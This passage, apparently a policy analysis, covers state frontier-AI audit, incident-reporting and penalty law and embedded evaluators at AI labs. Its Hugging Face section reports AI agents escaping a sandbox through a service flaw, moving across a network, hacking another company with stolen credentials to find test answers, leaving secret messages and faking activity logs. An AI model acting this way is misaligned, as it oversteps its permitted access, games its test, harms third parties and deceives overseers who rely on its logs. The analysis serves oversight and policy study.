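Illinois auditors will have less help with undefined terms, because the Act doesn't provide for state rules on audit methods. NYU Stern suggests that the emergency management agency publish nonbinding guidance on what makes an audit adequate.

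The EU also requires platforms to do more with the audit results. If a platform removes confidential information from the public version of its audit report, it must send the complete report to the regulators. If the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to set out how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, and it must justify rejecting any of them. The Illinois Act doesn't require a developer to respond to its auditor's recommendations.

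## Who may audit: qualification, independence and access

Illinois will require audits from 2028 but won't license the auditors. Two California laws of September 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813, regulate AI auditors but don't require developers to hire them. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required a yearly outside audit and sent the results to the attorney general, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis prepared for a July hearing, but the final version dropped that requirement.

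AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of auditors. SB 813 adds an optional credential, the title of independent verification organization (IVO).

### The register

From January 1, 2029, anyone who wants to offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California must first register with the state's Government Operations Agency. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor registers by submitting its contact details, the California laws it audits under, any certifications it holds, a description of up to 500 words and its standard operating procedure. The procedure must refer to the standards the auditor applies and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate.

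AB 1405 does not require auditors to pass an exam or have a minimum amount of experience to register. They must list any certifications they have, but they can register without any. The people on each audit must have the necessary skills between them, and the agency can adopt stricter professional standards later. Until it does, registration is little evidence of an auditor's competence.

A covered audit assesses compliance with state law, so a laboratory that only tests whether a model can help make a virus apparently doesn't need to register. An auditor checking a developer's compliance with the Illinois Act probably doesn't need to either, because "state law" in a California statute normally means California's own law.

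The independence rules are more specific:

- An auditor can't have a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though it can accept a reasonable fee.
- It can't audit systems or controls that it helped to design or run.
- Nobody working on the audit may seek or accept a job with the company while it is under way.
- Nobody may work on the audit who had material responsibility for its subject at the company in the previous 12 months.

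An earlier version also barred auditors from joining the company within 12 months after the audit. Without that rule, an auditor can seek a job at the company days after signing the report. US law is stricter for financial audits. An accounting firm can't audit a public company if the company's chief executive or chief financial officer worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year.

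Licensed accountants can meet the independence rules by following their own profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, California's Board of Accountancy investigates.

Within the audit's scope, the auditor's report must describe the results, any deficiencies and whether the company followed its own safety protocols. It must also describe any gaps in the evidence or access, which is useful because AB 1405 gives the auditor no right of access. But the report goes only to the company, which doesn't have to publish it or send it to the state.

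The agency can investigate an auditor after receiving a complaint. It can then remove the auditor from the register, after giving the auditor a chance to fix or contest the problem, and can refer the case to the attorney general. AB 1405 sets no fine of its own.

Running the register could be expensive. The agency estimated that a 2025 version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If 50 auditors registered and their fees had to cover the lower figure, each would pay $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that more easily than a small testing laboratory could.

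### How SB 813 lost its standards

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill on how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. Senator Jerry McNerney replaced its entire text the next month, and legislators went on to change their minds several times about who should decide what counts as safe. The versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and the dates in LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) give this sequence:

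| Version | Who sets the standard | What the outside body does |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Private organizations that the attorney general designates, each with its own plan | Certifies models and withdraws certification from those that fall short |
| January 2026 | IVOs that a new state commission designates, each with its own plan | Carries out its plan and reports every year |
| June 2026 | The commission | Audits models against the commission's standards |
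| August 24, 2026 | Nobody in particular | Checks whether a model meets the minimum safety requirements of state law |
| August 26, 2026 (became law) | Nobody in particular | Checks the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law |

The June version came closest to setting a measure. The commission would have written a "minimum compliance standard", for checking whether an AI system met state law requirements, and an "advanced safety standard", for systems that substantially exceeded them. By July, the bill required the commission to use "objective and clearly defined criteria" for several questions, including whether a system had reached an appropriate level of risk.

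The minimum standard would have had little to measure for frontier models, because SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety. The advanced standard might have been more important. To write it, the commission would have had to consider how many workable virus plans are too many, a question the hypothetical Company A answered for itself. The standard would have been voluntary and might have been vague, but if the commission had published a figure, a developer that ignored it would at least have had to explain why.

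The August 24 amendments deleted the commission and both standards. Amendments two days later narrowed the audit. Suppose a company promises to block dangerous biology requests with a filter. Under the August 24 text, an auditor might have tested whether the filter worked well enough to meet a legal requirement. Under the final text, the auditor checks whether the company has a sound procedure for testing the filter and acting on the results.

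Readers can easily miss this change. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final law beneath a summary that still describes the commission.

### Who chooses the metrics now

An organization applying to become an IVO must tell the agency which "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use. When judging the applicant, the agency must consider at least its ability to assess AI risks, its technical staff, how it manages conflicts of interest, and its independence from the companies it assesses.

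The state will therefore have criteria for judging auditors but not for judging whether a model is safe. One IVO might run a trial with 100 volunteers, while another gives the model a written biology test. The agency could approve both, and a developer could hire whichever IVO its model was more likely to satisfy.

Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and relevant changes to its governance and funding, but it doesn't have to report its findings about any model.

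It is reasonable to let IVOs try different methods, because nobody yet has a reliable test for catastrophic risk. The agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards. These groups could gradually recreate some of what the June version required, though SB 813 doesn't require them to agree on a measure.

SB 813's supporters wanted someone other than the developer to judge whether safeguards work. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* gives this as the purpose of the IVO model promoted by Fathom, the bill's sponsor. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm, argued that the state would set outcomes and independent experts would verify whether AI systems achieved them. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said a standing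 commission could update its standards faster than legislators could amend a law.

Those were good arguments for the June bill. Sen. Jerry McNerney promised then that California would be the first state to create voluntary standards for responsible AI development, according to his office's *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*. The final law keeps the experts but doesn't assign anyone to set the outcomes.

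The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed SB 813 in a letter written between the two August amendments. It welcomed the removal of the commission and the standards but considered the bill premature, because California had not decided which uses of AI needed an outside audit or what an audit should evaluate. It also pointed out that the bill would not require applicants to have a minimum level of experience, recognized accreditation or independently validated methods.

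The next day's amendments made the application requirements more detailed but added none of those three qualifications. A state title could therefore make a weak auditor look reliable. The Alliance also complained that the bill had no meaningful criteria for judging an applicant's metrics. That is true, even though the Alliance had just welcomed the removal of the state's standards.

The Alliance preferred international standards, noting that a joint committee of two international standards bodies had already published more than 20 on AI. Such standards would help auditors use consistent methods, but they would settle how to measure compliance only if one of them stated what result a frontier model must achieve. The Alliance also recommended that companies assess the impact of their own high-risk systems, which would not be an independent check.

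The California Chamber of Commerce objected more persuasively that the commission's seven members could not be expert in AI for health care, finance, transport and every other field. A commission limited to frontier models would have had a more manageable job.

### The deadlines in the governor's order

State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom signed on September 18, brings much of this work forward:

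| Step | Date in the statute | Date in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the IVO application requirements, criteria and suspension procedures | January 1, 2028 | May 1, 2027 |
| Set up the register and begin registering auditors | January 1, 2029 | December 1, 2027 |
| Ban on unregistered auditors | January 1, 2029 | No change |
| Recommend changes to state AI safety laws | None | November 16, 2026 |

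The order sets December 1, 2027, as the date for the register. Mondaq also gives May 1, but that date applies only to the IVO rules. The order creates no enforceable rights, so a company or campaign group can't use it to sue the agency for missing one of the earlier dates.

Newsom asked for recommendations on much stronger measures. One would require every large frontier developer to have IVOs on site for periodic audits and evaluations. Another would require independent verification of developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, under standards that an IVO considered adequate. The second would give a private organization a say in the standard used to evaluate developers, although the state would have approved only the organization and not its standard. Neither measure could start soon, because the agency has not yet designated an IVO.

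### Who chooses, pays, dismisses and edits

An auditor can have no shares in a company and no friends there, and still have reasons to please it. These depend on who controls the work. Financial auditing is a useful comparison, because the company pays there too but has less control over the rest:

| | Covered AI audit in California | Audit of a US public company's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The company | A committee of independent directors |
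| Who pays? | The company | The company |
| Who can end the contract? | The company, without telling the state | The company, but it must announce the change within four business days and disclose recent disagreements |
| Who controls the report? | The auditor writes it, and the company decides whether to publish it | The auditor writes an opinion that the company must publish |
| Who checks the auditor? | A state agency, after a complaint | A national oversight board, through regular inspections |

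SB 813 lets a developer pay an IVO at market rates, as long as the payment terms don't depend on the result. This prevents an obvious bribe, but an auditor may still worry about losing next year's contract, which can matter just as much.

The worry would be greater in AI than in most industries because there are so few large frontier developers. A specialist laboratory with three equal clients would lose a third of its income if it annoyed one of them and that client left. International ethics rules for accountants require extra safeguards once a single public-interest client supplies more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years running. A large accounting firm could easily stay under 15%, but most specialist laboratories, which may understand the models better, probably could not.

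The August 24 version of SB 813 would have barred an IVO from any "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assessed. The final version dropped "financial". Some change was reasonable, because the original wording might have disqualified any auditor that a developer paid. Legislators could instead have capped the share of an IVO's income that could come from one developer.

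### Three ways to pay

Credit ratings provide unusually direct evidence about who should pay auditors. Standard & Poor's charged investors for its bond ratings until 1974, when it began charging issuers, as Moody's already did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors paid, but after the switch its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise was concentrated among bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where the agency had most to gain from generous ratings.

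Of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006, 83% were eventually downgraded, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, even though the rating agencies' concern for their reputations should have restrained them. Bad models and a housing crash also contributed to the downgrades, so they are weaker evidence about the effect of payment than the 1974 switch is.

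The state could assign auditors instead. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain securities, but Congress replaced the plan with a study, and regulators never adopted the assignment system.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran an experiment on pollution audits at industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

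The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from assignment. Pollution also has a numerical limit, and a second inspector can measure the same chimney again. An AI auditor's opinion that a company "substantially complied" would be much harder to check.

A levy on the whole industry could also fund audits, so that auditors don't depend on their clients for payment. US public companies already pay a levy, but it funds the board that inspects their auditors, not the audits. Ten developers at the $500 million revenue threshold would raise $5 million a year if each paid 0.1% of its revenue. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed government or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer.

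A levy alone would not make auditors independent if developers still chose them, because an auditor would still want to be chosen again. If officials assigned auditors instead, they might choose badly or for political reasons. Assigning auditors at random from a list of qualified ones, such as California's IVO list, would reduce that risk. But the list would need enough competent organizations, each with enough staff to take on a company it had not expected.

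### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Independent auditors can do little if they can't see the evidence. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

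Anthropic and OpenAI have since made longer arrangements, on quite different terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's, which began in October. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors".

| Evaluator | What it can examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can see | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
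| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | OpenAI approves staff contacts and can request redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
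| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish findings |

METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest of these. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware and office space. Anthropic can't veto their findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. Reuters reported earlier that week that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. But Anthropic still chose its reviewer, and it keeps model architecture off limits even though trade secrets can be relevant to a model's risks.

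Apollo's assignment shows why this kind of access is necessary. A team of six will spend four months testing four claims, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes from the announcement:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not provoke them to do so.
3. Models have not tried it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

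An outsider with only a public model could test just part of the second claim. Testing the first requires training records, the third requires logs from inside the company, and the fourth requires the monitoring system and examples it might have missed. Before this, outside teams mostly tested models' capabilities. OpenAI says the capabilities tested in GPT-5 included hacking and planning laboratory work.

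Apollo's publication terms are a compromise. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request removals simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

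Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, argued that the agreements fall well short of that. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Von Arx said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who has not been approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

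OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the accord but not Altman's promise. That seems right, because the accord requires an outside auditor or evaluator but doesn't specify what that person may see.

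Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than auditing. It will help OpenAI debug training runs and improve alignment, which could make models safer, and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. If OpenAI later hired Goodfire for a covered audit in California, AB 1405 would prevent Goodfire from auditing any system or control it had materially helped to develop.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Five weeks before OpenAI announced these agreements, it fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The researchers and the company disagree about the reason. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports that the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking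 out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right, and both could be partly true. An employee could break a policy on sensitive information by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know. A company also has a legitimate reason to protect its secrets, even from a reviewer it has invited.

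But the dispute could make other employees more cautious, whatever the truth is. An evaluator learns from staff which records to request and which tests they distrust. Staff who aren't sure what they may disclose will probably disclose less, and the evaluator may never learn what it missed. METR proposed in October that developers allow private staff interviews, which would help if the company also put in writing what employees could discuss in them. AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees when they report the auditor's misconduct to the state, but not a developer's employees when they speak to the auditor.

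## Incident reports, investigations and penalties

State officials can learn about a danger without relying on auditors, because developers must send them incident reports and regular summaries of risk, and employees who contact them have some legal protection. But California's officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The state still sued OpenAI over the attack in November, under much older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Those laws let a court order a company to change how it tests its models, and could cost the company more than SB 53 would.

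### What developers must report

Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois all define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights, loss of control, and the materialization of a catastrophic risk. The fourth kind does not require actual harm. In the Illinois General Assembly's text, it occurs when a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

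These laws would not require OpenAI to tell anyone that the weights of its best model had been stolen unless the theft led to a death or an injury.

California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. An analysis by the California State Assembly counts the 15 days from the incident itself, which would be much stricter when a company notices a problem late. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers in California and Illinois have 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority.

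The reports can be very short. In Illinois, a developer must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. It may amend the report when it learns more, but it doesn't have to. Arnold and Llerena point out that such a report could leave out how long the developer took to notice the problem, whether there were earlier warnings, and how secure the test environment was. In the Carnegie report, Ziosi and others write that one of California's remaining tasks is to get the government enough information about serious incidents.

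The reports go to the state, not the public. Illinois exempts them from public records requests, though officials may pass them to legislators, the governor or the federal government. From 2029, the state's emergency management agency must produce a yearly report with anonymized information about the incidents.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

Large developers send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. These summaries matter because a company's most capable models are often ones it has not yet released, and it may run them with fewer safeguards.

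The summaries may not reach the people who could use them. Illinois limits access to officials with a specific need to know, and the provision that lets it share incident reports with the federal government doesn't mention the summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because assessments of unreleased models are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security. Some limits make sense, because a summary could show an attacker where a company is weak. But the state should still share the summaries carefully, since a state emergency agency is poorly placed to deal with a national security threat by itself.

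Arnold and Llerena also warn that a company can report less by assessing less, because no law sets a minimum for these assessments.

### Employees who contact the state

California and Illinois give special protection to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't retaliate against such an employee for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also can't use a contract to prevent such reports.

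In Illinois, a covered employee can report to the emergency management agency, the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The list does not include outside evaluators such as METR. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, said the company objected to how he communicated with METR. Provisions like Illinois's would probably not protect such conversations.

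Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for these concerns. In Illinois, the company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports quarterly with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

The Illinois Act doesn't list retaliation among the violations that carry a civil penalty, and it doesn't let individuals sue, so a dismissed employee would have to use the state's general Whistleblower Act. California's SB 53 gives employees stronger protection. A covered employee can ask a court for an injunction and recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

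New York's Act seems to have no equivalent section, so employees there would rely on the state's general labor law.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

While testing how well its models could hack, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The company ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. The sandbox's only link to the outside was an OpenAI service that fetched software packages from public repositories.

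The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get out. They moved from machine to machine in OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access. They then reasoned that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems using stolen credentials and other methods.

Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and announced it on July 16. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its own models were responsible. According to OpenAI (2026), it later brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done, and METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behavior.

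The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that METR's investigation found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

### Was the attack reportable?

| Kind of incident | The Hugging Face attack | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to model weights, causing death or injury | No known death or injury | No |
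| Harm from a catastrophic risk | An unsupervised cyberattack, but nobody died and the known financial harm was limited | No |
| Loss of control, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but with no known death or injury | No |
| Deception of the developer | Faked logs and secret messages, during a test of hacking ability | Arguably |

The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk. But the attack was far below the scale of death, injury or damage that the definition requires.

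That leaves deception, which has three conditions. The agents must have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The faked logs are strong evidence that they did.

The attack must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior". KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local similarly describes the law as covering incidents outside an evaluation. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading fits the words better, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The exclusion would cover a test in which researchers tempted a model to disable its own monitoring.

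Finally, the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet. Most capability improvements increase the possible harm somewhat, and this attack fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars in damage.

There is a reasonable case on the other side, because the attack showed that hundreds of agents could escape, coordinate and break into another company while concealing what they did. That is much closer to a catastrophic cyberattack than a better score on a hacking test would be. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy notes in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview escaped a sandbox earlier, a simulated user had told it to, and it didn't go on to hack anyone. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues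 OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. METR published its findings about the faked logs later that month. The attack was probably reportable on the evidence available by September, though a court could easily disagree about the increase in risk.

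An official's statement doesn't bind a court, but it would make fining OpenAI for failing to report awkward for the state. It also signals to other developers that they don't have to report similar incidents.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the escapes Anthropic and Meta disclosed soon afterward did not trigger the law either. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their 72-hour deadlines would not have applied. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If no incident qualifies, a lack of reports to the Office of Emergency Services could mean either that developers are obeying the law or ignoring it.

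State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the attack. He is probably right, because SB 1047's definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously when no user had asked it to, and critical failures of a developer's controls. The definition did not require an injury or deception, but the incident would have had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm.

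OpenAI now supports a stronger law in California. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. That description closely fits the Hugging Face attack. Engadget calls the proposal a reversal because OpenAI opposed "the bill in 2024", but that bill was SB 1047, not the current law.

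### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on November 16. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisances. It does not cite SB 53, though the state could use a violation of SB 53 to support its unfair competition claim.

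The state makes two main accusations, and no court has yet ruled on either. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that the testing itself endangered the public, and that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and its test environment was flawed. According to the complaint, in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

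The remark about internal policies relates most closely to SB 53's duty to follow a published framework, but in the complaint it mainly supports the claim that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading. That claim may be easier to prove than a breach of the framework, as the Midas Project's dispute with OpenAI in February suggests.

Bonta also had practical reasons to choose the older laws. Under SB 53, the state can seek a civil penalty for a developer's violations, but not an order to make the developer change its conduct. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is seeking injunctions, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits, and civil penalties. A nuisance claim also doesn't require a misleading statement or a death.

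The choice of law suggests that SB 53 added little to what the attorney general could already do after this kind of incident, though it doesn't show that OpenAI complied with SB 53.

The nuisance claim could depend on whether the danger from the tests outweighs their social value. OpenAI has a reasonable argument, because developers can't find out how well a model hacks without letting it try, and safety laws encourage such tests. The state can answer that OpenAI could have run the same tests in a better sandbox and watched them more closely. OpenAI has admitted that it didn't monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

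### How many times OpenAI lost control

The state alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS reports that the state says this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers have found. OpenAI had published 19 cases by October 16, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026).

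The two figures may not count the same thing. IBTimes UK points out that the 80 are self-reported incidents, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have involved an agent reaching one forbidden web page. No one can tell how serious the gap is unless OpenAI describes each incident.

Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to do that. The state alleges that the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). A formal investigation has an advantage over an incident report because officials can choose the questions. But if the state's account is accurate, California officials still had to sue to press for answers.

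OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from instructions. He also said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so. In these statements, he did not dispute the figure of 80 or explain why the public total is lower.

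The independent report can't settle what OpenAI knew before the attack. Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed to cover only June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how effectively it investigated and fixed the problem. Those are some of the main questions in the lawsuit.

### The other investigations

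States without a frontier AI law can also investigate. A coalition of attorneys general told OpenAI in a letter that it may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, protect employees who report unlawful conduct, and stop the tests that led to the attack until it could show they were safe.

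The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency began the inquiry that summer. The FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models.

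A subpoena is not a finding that a company broke the law. The FTC is relying on its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, under which a first violation usually leads to an order rather than a fine. A company that later breaks the order can owe more than $50,000 per violation, so an order could matter a great deal to a company that runs thousands of tests.

### Penalties and who may sue

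| Law | Who can sue | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois SB 315 | Attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| California Unfair Competition Law | Attorney general and some local prosecutors; people who lost money or property can seek an injunction and repayment | $2,500 per violation |
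| California public nuisance law | Attorney general, local prosecutors and people with a special injury | None fixed, but a court can make the company pay to remove the nuisance |

Illinois can penalize a company for failing to publish or send a required document, making a forbidden false statement, missing an audit, failing to report a critical safety incident, or breaking its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, so a late report would probably cost much less than $1 million.

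Public nuisance cases can be very expensive. In 2014 a California court ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion toward removing lead paint from homes. An appeals court later narrowed the order, and the companies settled for $305 million.

### When a fine is large enough to deter

The expected penalty that Coglianese and Lazer describe, which is the chance of detection (p) times the fine (F), deters a company only if it exceeds what breaking the rule would save (S):

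p × F > S

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). That is about $185 million a day. Suppose a company of this size has promised two weeks of outside testing before releasing a model that will raise its revenue by 2%, or about $3.7 million a day. Skipping the tests would bring in an extra $52 million.

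If the state had a one-in-four chance of finding out, the penalty would have to exceed $207 million to deter the company. California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which would outweigh only about six and a half hours of extra revenue from the new model even if the state were certain to find out.

Revenue overstates the gain, because running the model costs money and some customers would have paid two weeks later. But even if the gain were a tenth of the revenue, it would still be more than five times the fine.

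The same fine deters smaller companies much more effectively. A developer with annual revenue just above $500 million would bring in about $380,000 by skipping the same tests, so a $1 million fine would deter it if the chance of detection were above 38%. The European Union avoids this problem because its maximum fine rises with a company's turnover.

California is trying to get better at detecting violations. Its attorney general plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Hirst and Hossain, writing for the law firm Jenner & Block. But detection also depends on developers reporting incidents. A report gives the state a reason to investigate everything that led up to the incident, and the laws don't promise leniency in return. When it is arguable whether an event meets the definition of an incident, the company has a financial reason to decide that it doesn't.

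### Injunctions, reputation and the number of violations

The deterrence condition leaves out some of the largest costs. A court could forbid OpenAI from running certain tests until it had built a safer environment. If the order delayed a model by a month, the delay could cost far more than any fine in the state AI laws.

A lawsuit can also damage a company's reputation, especially if its internal messages become evidence. Business customers who give AI agents access to their own systems have good reason to care how well the developer controls those agents. But this damage is hard to predict and falls mainly on companies whose problems become public, so a developer that successfully hides an incident avoids it.

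The total fine also depends on what counts as one violation. The Unfair Competition Law's $2,500 looks trivial, but the state is asking for that amount from each defendant for each violation it proves. KQED reports that the attack on Hugging Face involved more than 17,000 automated actions. The possible totals are very different:

| If one violation is | Number | Maximum for each defendant |
|---|---|---|
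| One loss of control that OpenAI admitted | 80 | $200,000 |
| One agent that joined the attack | 700 | $1.75 million |
| One automated action in the attack | 17,000 | $42.5 million |
| One customer who saw a misleading promise | 1 million (hypothetical) | $2.5 billion |

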